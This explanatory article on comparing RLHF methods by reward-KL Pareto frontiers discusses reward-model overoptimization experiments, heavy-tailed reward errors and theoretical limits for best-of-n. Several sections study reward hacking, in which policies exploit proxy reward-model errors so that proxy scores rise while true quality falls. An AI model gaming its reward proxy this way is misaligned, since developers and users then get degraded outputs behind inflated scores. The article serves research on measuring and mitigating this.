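# Comparing AI alignment methods by Pareto frontiers

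## What a frontier comparison is

Alignment training brings a language model's responses closer to what people want, but it usually has a drawback. A model trained hard to raise its score on a scoring system drifts away from the original model, and a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may begin refusing harmless ones. Researchers who compare training methods therefore often plot a benefit against a drawback and call the method with the outermost curve better. The outer edge of such a plot is the Pareto frontier, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. It is the set of results that no other result in the comparison beats on one axis without doing worse on another.

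A common version of the plot shows reward, a numerical score for response quality, against KL divergence, a measure of how much training has changed the model. The training procedure produces both numbers.

### Where reward and KL come from

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2026) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, developers take a model trained to continue text and fine-tune it on example answers so that it follows instructions. Next, they collect preference judgements, in which people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores any response. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

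The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn judgements into scores. It sets the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 at exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. A response that scores one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the zero on a reward axis is arbitrary, and a reward of 1.0 is meaningful only when compared with another reward.

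Researchers call the model in training a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a prompt x, the policy π gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x). The reference model, π_ref, is the fixed model from which they measure the policy's movement, usually the fine-tuned model that the third step started from. The measure is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y drawn from π

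Researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy, taking the log of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, and averaging over responses and prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a KL of zero. At 5 nats, a typical response is about 150 times as probable under the policy as under the reference (e⁵ ≈ 148, where "typical" means a geometric average). Spread evenly over a 200-token response, that is only about a 2.5% increase in each token's probability. KL is not strictly a distance, since swapping the two models changes its value, but people in the field call it one.

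The third step then maximizes reward minus a charge for KL:

maximize E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller β leaves it freer to pursue reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and a policy without the penalty may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include such a penalty, and much research goes into how best to use a "KL budget".

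Several methods recur in the comparisons. PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those that scored better than a separate value network predicted, and limits the size of each update. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value network. It samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each response's score with the group's average. DPO (direct preference optimization), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains no separate reward model and samples no responses during training. It rewrites the objective above so that the policy's log-probabilities, relative to the reference model's, serve as the reward, and fits them to the preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss.

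Best-of-n does not train the policy. It draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The returned responses still follow a different distribution from the reference model's, so best-of-n also has a KL, and a larger n raises both KL and reward. The system must generate n responses for every query, which Rafailov and colleagues call impractical even for moderate n.

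### Dominance, with numbers

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every axis and strictly better on at least one. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) applies this definition to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose by hand, and concludes that developers can discard a dominated setting without losing anything. Paunova (2025) states the same rule for policies in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*.

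Suppose three methods have one result each. Method A has reward 1.0 at KL 5, B has 1.2 at KL 12, and C has 0.9 at KL 8. A dominates C because it has higher reward at lower KL. Anyone who wants more reward and less KL should choose A over C, however much weight they give to KL.

The definition does not rank A and B, because B has 0.2 more reward but also 7 more nats of KL. Choosing between them requires deciding how much extra reward justifies each extra nat. The break-even rate is 0.2/7, or about 0.029 reward per nat. B is better if the required rate is lower than that, and A is better if it is higher. The coefficient β in the training objective sets this rate. At β = 0.01, B scores 1.08 and A scores 0.95, where the score is reward minus β times KL. At β = 0.05, A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.60.

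So the frontier consists of A and B, but this depends on which methods are compared. B does not dominate C, because B has the higher KL, so C would be on the frontier if nobody had run method A. A result can also be on the frontier without being the best choice at any penalty per unit of KL. A fourth method with reward 1.05 at KL 10 would be on the frontier, since nothing dominates it, but B beats it at every penalty below 0.029 and A beats it at every penalty above that.

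Papers extend the idea from single results to whole curves. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, say that using reward-KL tradeoff curves is common practice and that a method is desirable when its curve dominates every other method's. On a reward-KL plot, the dominating curve lies higher at every level of KL. If two curves cross, which method is better depends on the range of KL.

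### Points, traced curves and the best possible curve

The word "frontier" gets attached to three different things on these plots, and it helps to keep them apart.

In practice, researchers measure a scatter of points. Rafailov and colleagues ran 22 training runs across several methods, varying each method's setting for how conservative the policy is, and evaluated the policy every 100 steps. Each evaluation produced one point, given by the average reward and average KL over a set of test prompts.

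A curve drawn through the points on a frontier plot is an interpretation of the results. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm with PPO by varying the KL coefficient and recording each run's results. The plot, titled a Pareto frontier, shows Gaussian-smoothed curves, which pass through KL levels at which nobody trained a model. The two curves are very close, and the paper attributes their differences mostly to noise. That is sensible, but a reader who saw only two smooth lines, one slightly above the other, might not reach the same conclusion.

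Researchers can trace a curve either by plotting finished models trained with different values of β or by following a single run as its KL grows. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, did both. They trained summarization models with six loss functions, including DPO's, swept β for each, and evaluated checkpoints every 2,000 steps up to 20,000. The benefit axis was the win rate against a fixed baseline, as judged by an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For DPO's loss, the segments from neighbouring values of β formed a nearly continuous curve, so the choice between the two approaches made little difference in that experiment. All the curves rose with KL, peaked and then fell. The falling part of each curve is not on a Pareto frontier, even when the plot contains only one method, because that method's peak has both a higher win rate and a lower KL.

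A frontier comparison can also include the best curve that any method could reach. For a given reward model, reference model and KL limit, some policy earns the most reward possible, and Yang and colleagues point out that this policy dominates every other technique by definition. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that around a thousand samples per prompt from the reference model are enough to estimate the best possible curve well. Without it on the plot, the outermost curve shows which of the tested methods did best, but not how much better a method could do.

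### The case for plotting frontiers

The main argument for comparing frontiers is that a single score is too easy to raise. A method with a KL penalty can usually get more reward from its reward model by lowering β and letting the policy drift. In a table that reports only reward, this would look like an improvement. Rafailov and colleagues make this point when they introduce their frontier plot, writing that slightly higher reward at much higher KL is "not necessarily desirable". Lambert also notes that PPO tends to end up at a much higher KL than best-of-n, so comparing their scores alone ignores that one policy has moved a long way and the other has barely moved.

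Using the same β for every method does not solve the problem, as the six-loss experiment of Tang and colleagues shows. All six losses reached a similar best win rate at about the same KL. But the two squared losses peaked near β = 1 and most of the others near β = 10, because the same β restrains the policy more strongly under a squared loss. A comparison at β = 1 would have favored the squared losses, and one at β = 10 the rest. Either would have found a winner among methods that are close to interchangeable over the full sweep. The experiment is probably the best evidence for comparing methods over a full sweep of β.

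KL has also been used as a common measure for comparing different kinds of algorithm. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online training, where the policy learns from responses it has just generated, with offline training on a fixed dataset. Because the two differ in compute and much else, the paper treats KL from the fine-tuned model as the "budget" each algorithm spends, which "allows for comparing algorithms in a calibrated way". At equal KL, the online version generally did better on all four datasets. The paper acknowledges that it did not make compute a main factor, although online algorithms tend to need more of it. A developer with limited compute and little concern about KL would want a different horizontal axis.

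Finally, a frontier lets readers compare methods without agreeing on how much each objective matters. Paunova observes that adding the objectives up with fixed weights assumes a single correct trade-off, while different deployments call for different ones. Given the whole curve, readers can compare methods at whatever limit they can tolerate, such as 6 nats. Some papers reduce a frontier to one number, the hypervolume, but this reintroduces a choice of scale. The reasoning behind frontiers is common in engineering and predates language models. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, likewise advises reporting overhead beside the primary metric, because a method that gains 3% while its overhead grows tenfold "has not unambiguously won".

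### What someone had to choose

None of this makes the plot neutral. Before there is a curve to look at, its makers have settled at least six things.

Whoever runs a frontier comparison chooses its axes, and even an axis labeled "KL" can measure different quantities. Rafailov and colleagues sum KL over the tokens of a response, so longer answers tend to accumulate more of it, while a per-token average would remove much of that effect. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports that its method, DAR, "consistently dominates the Pareto frontier" in a sweep over β. DAR holds the policy close to a blend of the initial model and the current policy, and the KL plotted for it is the matching blend of two divergences. A policy is normally much closer to its own recent version than to the initial model, so the blended figure will tend to be lower than the KL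 from the initial model alone. DAR may well be the better method, but the plot alone cannot show this because DAR's KL and the baselines' KL measure different things.

Researchers choose an evaluator for the benefit axis. It may be the reward model that training optimized, which is a proxy, or a separate score that stands in for the truth. The two can diverge. Rafailov and colleagues say they could compute a frontier in their sentiment task only because they knew the true reward, which was a sentiment classifier. For summarization and dialogue, they did not have the true reward and reported win rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

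Researchers choose the reference model from which KL is measured. Lambert says it is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier reinforcement-learning checkpoint. KL values measured from different reference models are not directly comparable.

Both numbers in a frontier comparison are averages over prompts that the experimenters chose. When Tang and colleagues compared online and offline methods, they found a wide gap in peak performance on the summarization and helpfulness data and a narrower gap on the other two datasets. Their main finding would have been weaker if they had tested only those other two.

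Researchers choose which settings to vary in a sweep, over what range, and how much effort to spend on each method. The largest test of how much these choices matter comes from outside language models. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained control policies for robots, navigation and video games on 114 datasets. Careful tuning often changed the ranking of algorithms. On 49 shared datasets, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ once both had been tuned. The choice of benchmark tasks could also reverse a ranking. Language-model training may be less sensitive to these choices, but it is probably not immune. The near-tie in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* came from default settings that earlier work had optimized for PPO, so the new method may have been at a disadvantage.

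Unequal tuning does not always undermine a result. Tang and colleagues used one fixed setting for the online algorithm and pooled the offline results over a sweep of settings. Trying more settings can extend a method's frontier but cannot shrink it, so this setup favoured the offline method, but the online algorithm still did better.

Researchers also choose which runs to show. The outer edge of a noisy scatter moves outward as dots are added, because more dots include more lucky ones. A method with 100 evaluated checkpoints therefore has an advantage over an equally good method with 10. Checkpoints from a single training run also share their random seed, data order and any early accident, so 100 of them don't count as 100 experiments. Krishnamachari similarly warns against counting a million data packets from one simulation run as a million observations, when they are one experimental unit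 observed a million times. A long row of dots on one side of a rival's curve may come from one good run.

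## True reward against KL: the 2022 overoptimization experiments

Some of a reward model's scores are wrong, and training a policy on them can increase the errors as well as the quality. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect at OpenAI and plotted it against KL. Many later reward-KL plots follow theirs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* cites the paper when it describes reward at a fixed KL budget as the typical measure of progress in the field.

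The experiments compare the proxy reward, which training optimizes, with a gold reward, which the experimenters treat as the true reward. Overoptimization is training on the proxy past the point where the gold reward begins to fall.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring a gold-reward curve with human raters would take new comparisons at many points along many runs. To avoid this expense, Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. They sampled pairs of responses from a policy, scored both with this gold model and marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, without adding noise. They set aside 10% of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

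The policy in most experiments was a GPT-3-type model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The researchers optimized it against each proxy with PPO and, separately, with best-of-n. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment on the penalty itself. Afterwards, the researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

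One prompt from the paper, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the problem with a 12-million-parameter proxy. The best of 10 responses by proxy score is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about tornadoes, which has a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). The best of 30,000 is a definition of a pothole, which is wrong but has a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer's.

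### Two curves with a peak

Single prompts are erratic, but the averages over many prompts are smooth. Gao and colleagues describe them in terms of d, the square root of the KL from the starting policy. For small changes KL behaves like a squared distance, so its root is closer to a distance in the ordinary sense. The gold reward R follows one law for each method:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

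The coefficients α and β are fitted to the curves separately for each method, and they depend on the proxy's size and training data. Roughly, α controls how the true reward rises at first, and β controls how it later declines.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, or 6.25 nats of KL, and returns to zero when d is 5, or 25 nats. Under this law, the gold reward always returns to zero at four times the KL of the peak.

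For PPO the slope is α − β − β log d, so the curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), with a height of β times that d. The decline after the peak is slower than for best-of-n, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The PPO formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, which no real training run could have. Gao and colleagues say the formula probably fails near the origin, but they kept it because the alternatives extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

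Both formulas came from trial and error on the data, so their fit to those data is weak evidence for them. There is stronger evidence for the best-of-n formula, which the researchers chose from runs with n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and which then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The coefficients varied smoothly with proxy size. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could be optimized further against them before the gold reward fell. Policy size made little difference to the KL at which the gold reward peaked, although the paper compares only two policy sizes.

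Gao and colleagues think the decline in gold reward comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better because that held in its training data, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high proxy scores would select partly for noise, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy, but it would keep rising.

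### The KL penalty under two evaluators

The penalty experiment is the most important one for frontier comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, with several strengths of KL penalty. At a given KL, the penalized runs reached a higher proxy reward than the unpenalized ones, so the penalty looks like an improvement on a plot of proxy reward against KL. But it made no measurable difference to the gold reward at a given KL, so a stronger penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping the run earlier.

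The two plots show the same policies at the same KL values, but one scores them by proxy reward and the other by gold reward. The penalty's advantage appears only in the proxy plot, so the extra proxy reward reflects no gain in gold reward. Evaluating these runs with the training reward model alone would have led to the false conclusion that the penalty improves the frontier of true reward against KL.

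*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* does not present this as a general law about KL penalties. There was some evidence that the result was sensitive to hyperparameters, and the experiments mostly used default PPO settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the growth of KL, so even the runs without a KL penalty were somewhat restrained.

Later evidence is more favourable to the penalty. Lambert states as a general rule that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, the opposite of the 2022 result. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO on an ordinary proxy does much better with a penalty than without one. That result alone is compatible with the early-stopping account, since a run that stops near its peak will beat one that continues past it.

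In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a benefit from the penalty that is harder to explain by early stopping alone. They tuned each method's strength and stopped runs early based on win rate, so the unpenalized runs also benefited from early stopping. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still had a win rate of 27.6% with the penalty and 21.7% without it. However, the comparison isn't at equal KL, and GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training preferences and the final judgments.

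The same paper also shows that a change in training can raise the gold reward at a given KL. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as gold. At regular intervals, they replaced the reference model in the penalty with the current policy. This gave a higher gold score at a given KL from the initial model than any fixed penalty strength they tried. In theory, a perfect optimizer could reach the same policy with one weaker penalty and no replacements, so the advantage seems to come from the path training takes. The paper's explanation is that training settles in regions where small changes to the policy matter less and the proxy is more accurate.

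Other work has tried to address the proxy's errors more directly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) models which responses the reward model has enough data to judge. Its method avoided overoptimization at larger KLs than the KL penalty, which helped mainly near the initial policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad proxy can do without fixing the proxy. Some recent large training runs omit the penalty, mostly where a fixed rule checks the answer instead of a learned reward model.

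### Why KL does not measure the amount of optimization

PPO reached much higher KLs than best-of-n in the 2022 experiments. Best-of-n's KL from the starting policy grows only with roughly the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL grows with about the square of the number of steps. The gold reward therefore rises and falls at higher KLs under PPO than under best-of-n. To reach 10 nats, best-of-n has to choose among tens of thousands of responses, while a PPO run may get there at an early stage.

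Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a good measure of progress within one method but a bad way to compare the amount of optimization between methods. They give two reasons. First, a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, such as opening every answer with the same harmless phrase, which raises KL without raising the proxy or gold reward. Second, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. For example, because KL is an average over prompts, a policy could respond completely differently to one prompt in a thousand and still have a low KL.

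Their alternative is to put the proxy score on the horizontal axis, since both methods directly optimize it. PPO and best-of-n look much more alike on that plot. At first PPO needs a larger rise in proxy score to get the same gold reward, but it later reaches a higher gold peak. This axis only works for methods that share a proxy, which excludes a direct comparison with DPO because DPO has no separate reward model. Gao and colleagues also failed to find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores themselves.

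The warning is relevant to later comparisons of methods at equal KL, such as Tang and colleagues' comparison of online and offline training, which treated KL as a budget. If KL is used to measure effort, Gao and colleagues' objection applies in full. If the aim is to keep the model near its starting point, equal KL is a reasonable basis for comparison, and best-of-n does get more gold reward per nat at low KL. The two reasons still matter then, because harmless changes also raise KL and serious ones can raise it very little.

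### When the reward error has a heavy tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can have a very high proxy reward at low KL without any gain in true utility. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility of a response and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

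Their first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL from the original. The proof moves a small amount of probability onto extreme values. As the threshold for "extreme" rises, less probability is needed to raise the mean, and under a heavy tail this amount shrinks fast enough that the KL approaches zero.

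Suppose the reward follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution that Kwa and colleagues use as an illustration. Values above 1,000 then have a probability of about one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% increases the mean by about 15 and gives a KL of 0.15 nats. Raising the probability of values above 100,000 to 0.01% also increases the mean by about 15, but gives a KL of only 0.0024 nats. For a standard normal distribution, increasing the mean by 15 requires a KL of at least 112.5 nats.

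The theorem applies to language models because a model's response is a sequence of tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. If V is light-tailed, a policy with a KL near zero has nearly the same average V as the starting model. So when errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies with a huge proxy reward, almost no KL and no more true utility than the starting model. On a plot of proxy reward against KL, such a policy would dominate every policy that raised its proxy reward by improving true utility.

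None of this requires the error X to be independent of the true utility V, but the paper's reassuring result does. If X and V are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true utility of the optimal policy grow without bound. A counterexample in the paper shows that light tails alone are not enough. In it, V is standard normal, and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad responses but makes large, unbiased errors about middling ones. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to overrated middling responses, so strong selection brings the average V back to zero.

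The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL would more likely grow together in practice. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores close to a normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but found none that a policy could usefully exploit. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.026, at a KL of more than 13 nats.

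Light-tailed, independent errors should not, however, produce the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent and that the features the proxy scored too highly lowered the gold-standard score. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made a proxy reward heavy-tailed. They raised its size to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, kept its sign, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on it with GRPO. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256. With a KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. They got steadier results with Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL. Higher orders in this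 family penalize large increases in a response's probability more severely. The experiment is a stress test, since Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The change also wouldn't have affected best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, because raising them to a power this way preserves that order.

### The curves since 2022

The rising part of the 2022 curves now has a fairly simple explanation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat alignment as picking a good response from many whose gold rewards are normally distributed. The best of n such responses exceeds the average by roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations, and selecting it gives a KL of roughly log n, so the gain grows with √KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* adds that the square root is exact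 for normally distributed rewards and only an upper bound for other light-tailed ones. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, give a similar upper bound for rewards with a fixed maximum. They also find that choosing randomly among the n responses, while favoring higher-scoring ones, reduces overoptimization when the proxy is poor.

Gao and colleagues saw that more comparisons gave better gold rewards, but they found no clean rule for how the coefficients changed. Aouad and colleagues fill this gap with a model in which the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL exceeds that logarithm, extra KL only optimizes the proxy's mistakes. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful KL by only about 2.3 nats.

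They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so those results hardly distinguish the two. Tests on the larger proxies favoured the square root. They optimized only by selecting or reweighting sampled responses, without training a policy.

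Gao and colleagues also considered repeated RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds. Their PPO law predicted that splitting the distance d equally across k rounds would add β·d·log k to the gold reward, so each further round would add less than the one before. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested such rounds against a gold model. Overoptimization shrank from one round to the next, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds, which broadly fits the prediction.

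Nearly all of this evidence has the same weakness as the original experiments, because the gold reward also comes from a model. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models tend to be correlated, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more than with people's judgments. They also note a second kind of overoptimization that their experiments can't detect, where the labels differ from what people want, for example because labellers prefer answers that only look right. Later researchers have used larger gold models, and they now commonly check policies with reward models that weren't used in training, but neither practice removes the problem.

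In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) used human ratings as the gold standard. They took existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and used either one rater's scores or GPT-4o's as the proxy. Then they gradually gave more weight to the items with high proxy scores and tracked the average human rating. The gain in that rating followed A√KL + B·KL, which is the 2022 best-of-n law with B in place of −β. With coefficients estimated on 30% of the items, this formula predicted the curve on the rest better than the square-root term alone did.

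The agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because Choi and colleagues derive their formula as a small-KL approximation that holds for a wide range of proxies, so the shape was to be expected. They checked it only up to 0.1 nats, whereas the original best-of-n experiments reached 6 to 10, and they say that a negative B indicates flattening and does not predict an eventual fall. Their human data therefore support the start of the curve but don't test the peak. When they trained actual policies with DPO, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL, and they measured it with a reward model instead of human data.

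## Best-of-n sampling and the theoretical limit on reward per unit of KL

In the 2022 experiments, best-of-n achieved more gold reward per nat of KL than PPO at low KL. For a given reference model and reward model, an exact formula gives the highest possible reward at each KL. Researchers can use it to check how close best-of-n comes to this limit, and they can estimate the limit before training a policy.

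### The best attainable curve

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple start from the usual objective, reward minus a penalty on KL, and write the penalty coefficient as λ instead of β. The policy that maximizes this objective has a known form:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/λ) over the reference model's responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The optimal policy can produce the same responses as the reference model, but it makes the high-reward ones more likely. When λ is large, the probabilities stay close to the reference model's. As λ approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-reward response.

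No policy with the same KL can earn more reward than π\*, because such a policy would score higher on the objective that π\* maximizes. Each λ therefore gives one point on the frontier, and varying λ traces the whole curve.

Suppose the reference model earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and a reward of 0 otherwise. At λ = 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the responses that earn 1 by e², or 7.39, so Z is 0.9 + 0.739 = 1.639. The probability of those responses rises to 0.739/1.639 = 0.451, a gain in reward of 0.351 at a KL of 0.408. This is the largest possible gain at that KL, so a reported gain of 0.4 would have to be a measurement error.

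Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain always equals λ times the sum of the two KL divergences between the policies, one in each direction:

gain = λ · [ KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π\*) ]

To prove the identity, we take logarithms of the formula for π\* and rearrange to get r = λ log(π\*/π_ref) + λ log Z. The average of r is λ KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) + λ log Z over the optimal policy's responses and −λ KL(π_ref ‖ π\*) + λ log Z over the reference model's. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and gives the identity. In the example, the two divergences are 0.408 and 0.294, and half their sum is 0.351. Unlike the square-root law, the identity requires no assumption about how the rewards are distributed.

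Using the identity for prediction seems to require the optimal policy, which nobody has, to compute the divergences. The paper avoids this by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the reference model between the reward and the factor exp(r/λ)/Z. To estimate it, one draws responses from the reference model, scores them, and weights each by exp(r/λ). The weighted average reward minus the plain average estimates the gain. The weighted average divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the average weight, estimates the KL. If one response in ten has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the weights at λ = 0.5 are 7.39 for that response and 1 for each of the others. The weighted average is then 7.39/16.39, or 0.451 again. The same scored samples can be used for every λ, so one batch is enough to estimate the entire curve.

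The estimate is least accurate at high KL, because the estimated reward can't exceed the best reward in the batch and the estimated KL can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. With 10 or 100 samples per prompt, the estimated curves were too low and ended at too small a KL.

Yang and colleagues proved that a policy near the curve must also resemble the optimal policy, π\*. If a policy's KL is within the budget and its reward is ε below the maximum, its KL from π\* is at most ε/λ. At λ = 0.5, a policy with reward 0.05 below the maximum has a KL from π\* of at most 0.1 nats.

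### A formula for best-of-n's KL, and where it fails

Placing best-of-n on the same plot requires its KL. For years researchers took this from a formula:

KL(best-of-n ‖ reference) = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula for the KL, log n − (n−1)/n, can be derived from the ranks of the responses. If u is the share of the reference model's responses that score below a given response, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for an ordinary draw from the reference model. For the best of n draws, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the KL between these two distributions equals the formula. It gives 0.19 nats for n = 2, 3.6 for n = 100 and 8.2 for n = 10,000. Gao and colleagues used it for their best-of-n curves in 2022.

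Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that every draw is a new response with its own reward. If the same response recurs, further draws change the policy less than the formula implies. Their simplest case is a model with two equally likely responses, one better than the other. However large n becomes, best-of-n can at most return the better response every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, while the formula's value grows without limit.

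For long, varied responses, the formula's error is usually negligible. If no response has a probability above one in a billion, the error is provably at most 0.00002 nats at n = 100 and 0.2 nats at n = 10,000. But for short factual answers to prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found the formula loose even at n of about 20, using Google's Gemma 9B model.

The example with rewards of 0 and 1 shows how this affects a frontier plot. Best-of-6 returns a good response with probability 1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.469, a gain of 0.369. The formula gives a KL of 0.958, but the true KL is 0.444 if ties are broken at random. With only two reward levels, best-of-6 is an optimal policy, the one for λ ≈ 0.48, so it lies exactly on the limit. At the formula's KL, the limit is a gain of about 0.575, so best-of-6 plotted there would appear to reach less than two-thirds of the limit.

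The error can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a trained policy gains 0.40 in reward at a KL of 0.80. By the formula, it dominates best-of-6, with more reward at lower KL. But best-of-7 gains 0.422 at a true KL of 0.559, so it dominates the trained policy.

The formula can only overstate KL, so it can only make best-of-n look worse, and Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published best-of-n curves conservative. They also propose an estimator based on the returned response's probability under the reference model. When that probability is tiny, the estimate matches the formula, and when it is large, the estimate is lower. In the example, if each reward level has only one response, the estimator averages 0.503 for best-of-6, much closer to the true 0.444. The estimator does not help when many responses share a reward, as when a grader marks thousands of differently worded answers simply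 right or wrong. Each answer then has a tiny probability, and the estimator returns about 0.958, although the true KL is still 0.444. The derivation assumes that no two responses have the same reward, which is reasonable for a learned reward model but not for a pass-or-fail check.

### Apple's measurements

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO, GRPO and DPO with the limit on two tasks. In the first, Pythia-1B, a small open model, summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. In the second, Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, had to respond safely to prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset designed to elicit harmful responses. The researchers estimated the limit from 10,000 reference samples per prompt, with λ between 0.01 and 10. For best-of-n, they varied n from 1 to 10,000 and used Beirami and colleagues' KL estimator. For the other three methods, they varied their hyperparameters.

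On both plots, best-of-n stayed on or near the limit throughout, and the trained methods were well below it at every KL tested. The highest reward gains within the plotted KL range were:

| | BeaverTails (Zephyr-7B) | TL;DR (Pythia-1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 | 0.385 |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 0.282 |
| PPO | 2.084 | 0.214 |
| DPO | 1.690 | 0.218 |

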